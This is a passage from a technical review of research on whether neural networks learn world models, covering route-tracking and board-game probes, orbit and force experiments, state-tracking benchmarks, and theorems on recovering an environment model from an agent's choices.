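On this account, a network can fail the compression test even if it tracked its position correctly up to the intersection where the two routes meet. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes to the same intersection, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the correct intersection could be read from the network's activations after both routes. The errors came later, as the continuations led into unusual rides. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the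 compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The control with random errors had ruled out isolated mistakes as the explanation for failures, but it had not ruled out a network that loses track of its position.

The explanation is convincing but incomplete. Continually strengthening the pattern for the true position raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, so much of the failure remained. The explanation also applies only to the random-walk network. In the two shortest-path networks, Beckmann and colleagues could identify the position with 90 per cent accuracy for only 13 per cent of intersections in one and 17 per cent in the other. Their measure is stricter than the one Vafa and colleagues reported, which was average probe accuracy and came to over 90 per cent. The original conclusion still looks right for the shortest-path networks.

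### Training a model to keep track

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) suggest why ordinary training may not produce a consistent state. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so it doesn't have to condense the past into a single summary. They added a second training task, in which a small helper network predicts the transformer's next final-layer activations from its current ones and the next token, and the transformer is trained to make that prediction possible. They prove that a transformer that does both tasks perfectly must summarise everything in the past that matters for the future.

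Beckmann and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on random walks, using networks of the same size. The method raised the share of streets they could recover with a probe from 82 to 95 per cent. It improved behaviour less, raising compression from 0.52 to 0.56 and success under detours from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the shortest-path experiment and got almost the same results as the original. The compression score was 0.11, and 69 per cent of routes were valid at 1 per cent detours. Training the network to predict several turns ahead, with extra terms to keep its predicted states consistent, raised these figures only to 0.14 and 73 per cent. So far, changing the training task has made much less difference to the taxi networks than changing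 the routes.

### Chess against a hostile opponent

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, criticise the need to choose a probability threshold, and their test doesn't use one. A program plays legal chess moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply from the model, and a single illegal reply proves that the model has not fully learned the rules. If the program finds no illegal reply, that doesn't prove the model is reliable.

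One study tested 24 small networks and found that none always played legally. The most direct attack chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply, and it succeeded in at least 97 per cent of games against every network trained on random games. The study also found that in most of the networks, unlike in Othello-GPT, the board that a probe could read from the activations had no causal role in the choice of move.

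In chess, training on random games sometimes gave worse results than training on high-quality games. With ordinary training on 500,000 games, networks trained on random games made an illegal move in 95 per cent of their games against an opponent playing at random, compared with 82 per cent for networks trained on high-quality games. With larger training sets, the rate was 67 per cent after training on 10 million random games and 11 per cent after training on 16 million human games. One possible reason is that a network trained on good games beats a random opponent quickly, so it has fewer chances to make an illegal move.

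### State tracking in newer language models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested transitions directly by asking language models to predict the next state of text-based environments. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the model must describe what happens after an action such as opening a drawer. With three examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly the right description 77 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 67 per cent. A much smaller Qwen model reached 99.9 per cent after training on about 40,000 recorded sessions. The Qwen result shows what a language model can learn from records of transitions, but not what it learns from ordinary text.

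Small errors could still add up over a long session, so the researchers let agents act inside the Qwen model's simulation and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the household, 59 per cent of the replayed sessions succeeded on average, compared with 62 per cent when the agents worked in the real environment from the start. In a simulated online shop, where search results are much harder to predict, 20 per cent of the replayed sessions succeeded, compared with 30 per cent.

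The most recent evidence comes from StateBench, a test introduced in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026). Each problem gives several variables starting values, then lists up to 64,000 changes, and the model must work out the final values. StateBench has four levels of difficulty. At the easiest, variables keep their first value, and at the second, new values can overwrite old ones. At the third, a change can add to a variable's current value, as in x = x + 5, and at the fourth, two variables can swap values.

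Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash all did well at the first two levels. At the two harder levels, their accuracy fell to chance once the problems reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The difference makes sense because when new values replace old ones, a model can find the answer by looking back for the latest assignment. With additions and swaps, almost any earlier step can affect the result, so one mistake may make everything after it wrong. Real programs include both kinds of problem. In a set of short Python programs, the researchers found many where few steps affected the output and many where most did.

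How well a model learns to track changes also depends on the type of network. When the researchers trained small networks on problems with up to 256 changes, transformers did not fully learn the swapping problems, even at the lengths used in training. Recurrent networks, which update a fixed-size memory after every token, learned them perfectly, and the best version still worked on problems about ten times longer than those it had trained on.

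## Checking whether good predictions rest on causes

A model can track how a state changes without representing what causes the change. Astronomy has a famous example. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one of its two focal points. Anyone who knows the ellipse can predict where the planet will be years ahead. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force of attraction between the sun and the planet,

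F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

Extending an ellipse and computing the gravitational force give the same predictions for a planet on an undisturbed orbit. Only the force calculation can predict what would happen if the sun became heavier, because the equation of an ellipse doesn't include the sun's mass. Orbits are therefore a good test of whether a network predicts by continuing a curve or by computing a force.

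### Good orbits, nonsensical forces

Vafa, Chang and two colleagues, three of the four from the taxi experiments, simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each for *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They recorded every body's position at regular intervals, sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

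They then fine-tuned the network (trained it further on a new task) to output the force on a planet. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points and had the network fill in the rest. Its answers were poor, but a simple method that used the two labelled points with the most similar masses, positions and velocities did well, so the labelled points provided enough information.

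Next they fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems. They applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of its predictions. The search returned five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. When they applied the search to the simple method's predictions, it found Newton's law all five times.

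Vafa and colleagues write that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so the search may just have been fitting the errors in that network's predictions. Either way, the results show no sign of Newton's law.

The comparison also favoured the simple method because it was given the masses. A light planet follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the network could not work out that mass from the positions. The researchers labelled two points in every test system, but this only partly makes up for the missing masses. The missing masses can't explain the poor results for our own solar system, because there the researchers rescaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1, which removes the effect of mass. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion.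 The search then returned F ∝ m₁e⁻ʳ, which is still wrong.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that a network could fail to learn. Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, called the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learning system's tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when the data allow both. The probe examines what a network learns from a few new examples, whereas a linear probe examines the network's activations.

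One of their test cases is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token is a step left, a step right or a pause. The sequences "right, pause" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The test of a network trained on such sequences has five steps:

1. Choose the world model to test for. Here, it assigns each sequence the position where the walker ends up.
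2. Give every position a random label, 0 or 1, and build a dataset of 100 sequences with the labels of their positions.
3. Fine-tune the network on this dataset and have it label sequences that it has not seen.
4. Repeat this for 100 datasets with new random labels, starting from the original network each time.
5. Compare the labels that pairs of sequences received across all the datasets.

If the network extrapolates from the walker's position, "right, pause" and "right, right, left" should always get the same label. Sequences that end at different positions should often get different labels. For two sequences with predicted labels y and y′, the two scores are

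respecting state = P(y = y′ | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(y = y′ | different states).

The researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get. They did not measure accuracy, because either label could be right for a position with no labelled example. The table gives the scores for the walker and Othello. The LSTM and Mamba-2 are recurrent networks.

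| Network | Walker: respecting | Walker: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on sequences | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on sequences | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained on sequences | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The trained networks' top predictions were always legal moves for the walker and were legal at least 99 per cent of the time in Othello. Yet none of the networks consistently extrapolated from the state. They did better when the walker's line had fewer positions.

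A network can have the board in its activations and still not rely on it when it learns something new, so the Othello scores are compatible with the linear probes that read the board almost perfectly from Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right, which is all that training on the next move rewards.

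For orbits, the state consists of continuous quantities, so the researchers used random linear functions of the state as labels and measured how similar the network's predictions were for each pair of orbits. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

The practical meaning of a low score is less clear. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks on three questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlations with accuracy are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with better combined probe scores did worse. The paper reports that they did better, but it gives the correlations without their signs. Training on games lowered the transformer's probe scores but raised its accuracy on the question about disc colours from 75 to 96 per cent. A low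 score is evidence that a network doesn't extrapolate from the chosen state, but the network may still have learned a lot that helps with questions about that state.

The researchers also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, each model received 450 positions and ten force values, without being told that the values were forces. Most of their predictions for the other positions were poor. These models are now old, and the task required them to guess what the numbers meant.

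### A poor map of the solar system

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. The network stored a separate list of 768 numbers for each bin, initially set at random. Neighbouring bins therefore started out as unrelated as bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network had to learn their order from the data.

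Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to these lists in the trained network and got an R² of about 0.86 for both coordinates. On the resulting map, a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. They argue that this distortion makes it impossible to compute the force, which depends on distance. Their argument is plausible but unproven. The network predicted positions very accurately, so it must have had good information about them in some form, and they acknowledge that the map could be stored in a way that linear probes miss.

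In smaller experiments with sine waves, they found that the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, a network with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

Entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids the problem, because nearby positions are similar from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. When a network generates an orbit, it uses its own predictions as input, so small errors build up. The planets they simulated soon fell into the sun or flew off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to recover from small errors. With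 the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

### Two past positions or a hundred

Even with this repair, a network that could use a long stretch of the orbit mostly learned Kepler's description. Liu and colleagues therefore varied how many past positions it received. Newton's laws require only two, because for a short time step Δt,

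r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last bends the path towards the sun. A network with only two positions has no long curve to continue, so it has to compute something like this last term.

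The researchers used linear probes to look for the force, the lengths of the ellipse's two axes, and a vector giving the ellipse's direction and elongation.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

In between, the force scores fell and the ellipse scores rose as the network received more positions. Networks that received more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between these networks by prediction error alone would have picked the one that represented the force less precisely.

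The linear probe's near-perfect force score is possible even if the network never computes acceleration as a separate step. The formula above can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a linear combination of three positions, two from the input and one that the network predicts, so a probe that can read all three from the activations can also read the acceleration. The researchers also did not edit the represented force, so it is unclear whether the network uses it.

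The result weakens any argument that transformers can't learn forces, because the same kind of network gave very different results depending on the format of its input and the length of its history.

### Doubling the pull of the sun

The following example, which does not come from any of these papers, shows what a force in the activations would still leave out. A planet circles the sun at radius 1, in units where GM, the gravitational constant times the sun's mass, is 1. On a circular orbit, the squared speed is GM/r, so the planet's speed is 1. Then GM suddenly doubles to 2. At that instant, the planet's position and speed are unchanged, but the pull on it is twice as strong.

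Two quantities stay constant from then on. One is the energy per unit of the planet's mass:

E = v²/2 − GM/r = 1/2 − 2 = −3/2.

The other is the angular momentum per unit of mass. The planet is moving at right angles to the line from the sun, so this is the radius times the speed, which is 1.

At its nearest and farthest points, the planet again moves at right angles to that line, so its speed there is 1/r. Substituting this into the energy gives

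1/(2r²) − 2/r = −3/2.

Multiplying by 2r² and rearranging gives

3r² − 4r + 1 = (3r − 1)(r − 1) = 0.

The solutions are r = 1 and r = 1/3, so the planet now moves along an ellipse between these two radii. It reaches its nearest point, on the far side of the sun, after about 1.2 units of time. A model that continues the old circle predicts a constant radius of 1 and places the planet only about a fifth of the way round by then.

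A network that represents the force could make a similar mistake. Liu and colleagues set GM to 1 in all their orbits, so their networks were never trained on a stronger pull. Two positions also show only where the planet is and how fast it is moving, and measuring how sharply its path bends takes at least a third. The network with two positions would therefore keep applying the old force even as it received the planet's true positions after the change. A network with a long history could in principle detect the new curve, but its training included no sudden changes. To answer the question in advance, a model needs GM as a variable that someone can set from outside.

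Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, point out that more data from the same conditions cannot show whether a model's good predictions rest on causes. In one experiment, they trained simulators of shallow water at a gravity of 1.0 and tested them at 1.5. One simulator had a built-in rule that gravity multiplies a particular part of the equations, and it learned the rest from data. Its error was almost zero, whereas a version without the rule had an error about as large as the variation in the data. Because the researchers supplied the rule, this result does not show that a network can learn the role of gravity by itself. The simulators also failed when the researchers changed parameters whose role they had not built in.

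In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on orbits with many masses. They scored how well the predicted force directions matched the true ones, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none on average. After fine-tuning on 25 force values per orbit, an ordinary network scored 0.34. A network that used positions relative to the star and had an extra training task about motion scored 0.54. On new orbits around stars with twice the mass, the two networks scored 0.27 and 0.41. These results come from a single training run. They also show little about how the networks respond to mass, because a heavier star changes the strength of the force at a given position but not its direction.

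### A failed test with more than one explanation

A network can also fail a test because it starts from the wrong state, even if it has learned the law. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted six video generators to show how a lamp hanging from a ceiling swings during an earthquake. They trained the generators only to match the correct video, with no term for any physical law.

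A real pendulum takes about 7 per cent longer per swing at 60 degrees than at 10. This effect accounted for less than 1 per cent of the motion in the training videos, measured by squared displacement, yet five of the six generators reproduced it. When the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the shaking halfway through, these five followed the change accurately in at least 53 of 63 cases.

One of the five, HunyuanVideo, also failed when it was given only a still image of a lamp at 60 degrees. It produced a video in which the lamp didn't move. Given two seconds of video ending in the same position, it produced a normal swing. A still image does not show the lamp's speed, and the generator apparently failed to start the lamp from rest in an unfamiliar position. Someone who tried only the still image might have concluded that the generator had learned nothing about gravity. The researchers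 never changed the strength of gravity, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the generators could predict the effect of doing so.

### When nobody knows the law

The tests on orbits relied on Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues needed it to decide which quantities make up the state, and Liu and colleagues needed it to know to look for a force. Both teams acknowledge this limitation. In a field where the law is unknown, researchers can test several candidates, but the network may have learned something nobody thought of. Symbolic regression doesn't need the law in advance, but it does need the right variables. Researchers who didn't suspect that mass mattered would leave it out of the search.

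Researchers can still compare predictions with experiments. To check what a model predicts for a heavier star, they need observations of planets around heavier stars, not a theory of gravity. A wrong prediction shows that the model can't be trusted for that change, while a correct one supports the model only for similar changes.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find an unfamiliar law by running experiments. It uses 22 simulated worlds, including one where a force periodically reverses and others with hidden particles. The model chooses where to place test particles, observes their paths and revises its ideas over several rounds. It then submits an explanation and a program that predicts the motion. To pass, the model needs a program whose squared error is below 10 per cent of the variance in the test paths, and an explanation that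 scores at least 0.9 out of 1 against criteria written by experts.

In May 2026, the strongest of eleven models passed about half of the worlds and consistently failed those that required discovering something hidden. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. Newer models may do better, but the grading would still depend on experts who already know the law. For a law that nobody knows, researchers could check only the predictions.

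## Recovering a model of the environment from an agent's choices

Researchers can check an agent's choices as well as its predictions. When a competent agent picks one of two bets, its choice is evidence about which bet is more likely to pay off. Richens and colleagues use this idea in their theorem, which shows how to reconstruct an environment's transition probabilities from an agent's choices. An observer gives the agent many multi-step goals and notes only its first action for each one.

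### The agents and goals in the theorem

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that don't change over time. The agent sees the full state at every step. It must be possible to get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent mistakes, such as a robot breaking when it falls down the stairs. The agent's policy is a deterministic rule that chooses an action based on the goal and the history so far.

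A goal consists of sub-goals, each of which requires a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form a sequence, and some goals can be met by completing any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might deal with a broken machine either by completing a series of repair steps, each with the right result, or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

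An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to a chosen depth n,

P(agent reaches the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent reaches it).

If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

The agent has to handle many goals because its choices for one goal contain too little information. With 20 states and 5 actions, a list of one action per state takes about 46 bits, which is far too few to specify what each action is likely to do in each state.

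### Finding where the agent switches

Suppose a robot can push a stiff swing door, which opens with probability 0.7 on each push. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left first and then open the door at most k times in its next ten pushes at the closed door, or turn right first and then open it more than k times in ten such pushes. The robot may take as long as it likes to return to the door between pushes.

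The robot can't influence how many of the ten pushes succeed. It can only choose the alternative that is more likely to come true, and its first turn reveals which one it chose. The goal depth is 21 because the first turn is one sub-goal and each of the ten pushes adds two, one for reaching the door and pushing it and one for the result.

The observer repeats this with different values of k. The number of successful pushes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these probabilities:

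| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Better first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A perfect agent switches from right to left at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. The estimate is exactly right only by luck, because the agent would switch at the same place if the door opened with probability 0.72.

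An imperfect agent may choose the worse alternative. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can do so whenever the worse alternative is at least half as likely as the better one, which is true at k = 6 and k = 7. It might therefore switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. With a failure rate of 0.2, it must choose correctly at every k, so it would switch at 7. The observer recovers the whole transition model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

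### How accurate the estimate is

For an agent with failure rate δ on all goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues prove that the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 101 (50 trials) and no failures, the bound is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would need a depth of 1,001 for the same bound.

The bound is weak for rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a collapse, the permitted error at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times that probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without having learned that the collapse is possible.

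The theorem also includes a second formula, in which the error for small δ and large n scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n). With no failures, the error falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. In the appendix, the general bound follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how likely a random count is to fall far from its average, and it holds for every n and every δ below 1. The derivation of the second formula replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve and then approximates the curve near its centre. This requires a small δ and a large NP(1 − P), where N is the number of trials, so the formula doesn't cover rare transitions. The derivation also uses a slightly different estimate, in which the observer subtracts one half from the switching point before dividing by N.

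The faster formula is therefore an approximation for fairly common transitions. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, using the constants printed in the appendix, it gives about 0.06 at 50 trials, only slightly better than the general bound of 0.07. At 500 trials, it gives 0.006, compared with 0.022 for the general bound.

An agent that never chooses the worse alternative switches at the median number of successes, which differs from the average by at most one, so the error is at most 1/N, or 0.02 for 50 trials. This simpler argument establishes the faster rate for perfect agents, but the rate is only approximate for slightly imperfect ones.

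### Agents with only immediate goals

In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next state, its choices place no limits on any single transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. Suppose a robot at a door has to open it on the next step and chooses to push instead of pull. An observer learns that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling, but both actions could work 1 per cent of the time, or both could work 99 per cent of the time.

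The proof uses environments in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices carry no information about those probabilities. An agent with immediate goals may still have a transition model, but it doesn't need one.

### A test in an environment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. Each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state, so these outcomes had an average probability of at least 0.2.

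The experiment used a simpler procedure, in which the agent chooses whether to try for a run of successes or a run of failures. In the door example, a perfect agent would rather try for three successes in a row than for one failure, because 0.7³ is 0.34 and the chance of a failure is 0.3. But it would rather try for one failure than for four successes in a row, because 0.7⁴ is 0.24. These two choices show that the probability of success lies between 0.68 and 0.72. The table gives the average error of the recovered probabilities.

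| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The method still worked fairly well because the agents' average failure rate was low. Increasing the goal depth beyond about 50 hardly helped, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

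The experiment is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the researchers had built these agents to learn a transition model and plan with it. The results show that the procedure can recover such a model from the agents' choices alone, but not that an agent built without a model would develop one.

### Goals that need almost no knowledge

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. For random agents, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose its first action would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment.

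This extension also shows how unusual the goals are. A robot that could see nothing would still eventually reach the door by wandering at random and complete its ten pushes. It only needs to know which alternative is more likely, and it uses that knowledge once, to choose its first action. Cifuentes suggests that the extended result might fail if slow agents were penalized.

Setting these goals is close to asking the agent for the probability directly. A robot that delivers parcels reliably might still do badly on them because nobody trained it to count door openings, and the theorem wouldn't apply to that robot. So the theorem's relevance to real agents depends on how many of them can achieve such goals.

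The formal goals are also very complicated. A 50-trial goal contains about 10¹⁵ alternative sequences, although a person could describe it in a sentence. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, Cifuentes shows that goals need only two alternatives, a run of successes or a run of failures. The error then falls as (log n)/n.

There is some evidence that ordinary goals can be enough to recover a model when an observer has access to more than the agent's choices. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers a transition model from an agent's Q-values, its estimates of the total reward to expect after each action. The agent controlled a simulated arm and had trained only on moving the fingertip to given positions. New policies trained entirely inside the recovered model did almost as well as possible on three kinds of goal that the agent had never pursued.

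In a related experiment, agents with networks of different sizes trained on only four goals. The models recovered from agents that earned more reward were more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. This result supports the link between competence and knowledge of the environment, but Q-values are internal to the agent, so an outside observer usually can't see them.

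### Certifying one transition at a time

A failure rate that holds for every goal is a strong assumption. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that no imperfect agent can satisfy it at every depth. The argument covers deterministic agents that choose actions using only the goal and the current state. Suppose such an agent reaches some goal 95 per cent as often as the best possible agent. If the task is to reach that goal 14 times, returning to the start each time, its chance of success falls to 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent, of the best agent's. With enough repetitions, this ratio falls below any chosen level.

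The proof assumes that the agent acts the same way on each repetition as it does when it has to reach the goal only once. But the sequence of repetitions is a different goal, so the agent could act differently, which makes the result less general than it sounds.

It doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns goals up to a fixed depth. But it makes deep goals a less reliable way to compensate for a high failure rate, because that rate may rise with depth. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of getting stuck on each trial, so that 1 − δ is 0.99ᴺ for N trials. For a probability of 0.5, the general bound falls to its lowest value, 0.08, at about 100 trials and then rises.

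Lu and colleagues propose certifying each transition separately. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1 successes in N trials. The first alternative is more likely if P is below (r + 1)/(N + 1). In the door example, a perfect agent would first prefer the smaller number at r = 7, which puts the probability between 7/11 and 8/11. The estimate is the midpoint, about 0.68. For a certified transition and δ below 0.5, they prove that

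|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

The theorem describes N as the goal depth, but the proof uses it as the number of trials. For a probability of 0.5, 50 trials and no failures, the bound is 0.0098, compared with 0.07 for the general bound at the same depth. This is partly because the general bound is loose for a perfect agent, whose error can't exceed 0.02.

For imperfect agents, the last term doesn't shrink with more trials. When δ is 0.05, the new bound is 0.025 at 50 trials and never falls below 0.014, so the general bound is the tighter of the two after about 1,300 trials.

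A more serious limitation for anyone who wants to learn about an unknown environment is that Algorithm 1, which certifies the transitions, takes the true transition probability as an input. It works out the range of probabilities consistent with the agent's choices and certifies the transition only if the true probability lies in that range. The low error on certified transitions therefore results largely from how the algorithm selects them. The algorithm also looks only at the agent's first actions and doesn't check whether it goes on to reach the goals.

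Lu and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and suggest taking the true probability from a simulator, recorded data or separate measurements. They also acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't extend to a fully unknown environment. The certificate is still useful as an audit, because it shows where an agent's choices match probabilities that the auditor already knows. Once the auditor has established the agent's competence on these goals, they can calculate the estimate without the true probability.

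But that competence is hard to establish for Richens and colleagues too, because the failure rate compares the agent with the best possible agent, whose chance of success depends on the unknown probabilities. If a robot reaches a goal in 60 per cent of runs, an observer can't tell whether the best possible rate is 60 or 90 per cent. An observer who can watch enough runs to measure the robot's success rate could also estimate the door's probability directly by counting how often it opens.

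Without independent evidence that the agent is competent, the recovered numbers may describe an environment that does not exist. Lu and colleagues show that when an agent performs badly, someone can construct a false transition model in which the same behaviour looks competent. Richens and colleagues note that if the observer instead assumes the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own transition model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is true. This could help an agent's overseers find out what it expects its actions to do.

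In practice, few transitions may pass a strict test. Lu and colleagues trained agents on 4,000 random steps in a grid world with 20 states and tested transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. At 100 trials, 7.3 per cent of these transitions passed when δ was 0.01, and 29.2 per cent when it was 0.1. These agents had an explicit transition model.

In a maze with 625 positions, the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to use the pen and paper. The certificate therefore identified places where planning worked, although one maze is little evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere.

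### The good regulator theorem

The idea that success requires a model goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem about regulators, systems that keep something in a desired condition, as a thermostat does. They concluded that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The phrase is still influential, but it goes well beyond what the theorem proves.

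Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only good regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", as John Baez and John Wentworth had already noted in blog posts. Richens and colleagues add that, under strong assumptions, the theorem shows only that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state with a fixed action. Conant and Ashby count this list of responses as a model, even though it could contain the same action for every state.

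Virgo and colleagues prove a version of the good regulator theorem that covers all good regulators, but it uses "model" in a different sense. They show that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives information. These beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation, and they can be trivial.

Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop. It has only one internal state, so the observer can attribute to it only a single, unchanging belief that the environment is in a state where the doorstop works. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. Conant and Ashby had concluded that designers might as well start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues reject this because some regulators succeed with only a trivial model.

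The theorem on general agents avoids the main weakness of the older result by assuming much more about what the agent can do. A doorstop, for example, can't meet its conditions, because it can't act differently when its goal changes. The theorem also yields numbers that people can compare with the real environment.

### Knowledge in the choices and planning in the agent

The paper appeared in the proceedings as *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025). The version of the title with "contain" instead of "need" is closer to what the paper proves, since the agent might not use the information in its choices to plan.

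A robot could store an answer to every question about ten pushes at the door, and an observer would correctly infer from those answers a probability of 0.7 that a push opens it. The same robot might have a separate habit of avoiding the door when choosing a route, as if it hardly ever opened. If the robot planned with a single transition model, it would use the same probability in both cases.

An observer could test whether a robot uses a single model by recovering the probability from different kinds of goal, such as counts of successes, runs of successes and choices of route. Clear disagreement between the estimates would be evidence against a single model. Agreement would make one more plausible, but a robot with a large enough set of consistent stored answers would also produce estimates that agree.

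## What the answer tells you about robustness

An accurate transition model lets an agent plan for new goals as long as its environment keeps working the same way. Robustness concerns what happens when the conditions of use differ from those of training, which researchers call a distribution shift. Examples are a closed street and a barometer needle that someone holds down. Whether a world model helps depends on what has changed.

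### A shortcut before and after the background changes

Suppose a network is trained to sort photographs of cows and camels, with equal numbers of each, and that 95 per cent of the cows stand on grass and 95 per cent of the camels stand on sand. The network could go by the ground, which would give the right answer 95 per cent of the time, or by the animal's outline, which would give the right answer 90 per cent of the time because some animals are far away or half hidden.

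Training favours the ground over the animal's outline. If the two cues make independent errors, they disagree on 14 per cent of the photographs, and the ground is right on about 68 per cent of those. The most accurate network therefore follows the ground whenever the cues disagree, so it gives the same answers as a network that ignores the animal. It scores 95 per cent on a test with similar photographs, and an evaluator who saw only the scores would prefer it to a network that uses outlines.

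Now suppose someone uses the network in a region where each animal stands on grass half the time. The ground no longer helps distinguish them, so the network's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. A network that uses outlines still scores 90 per cent.

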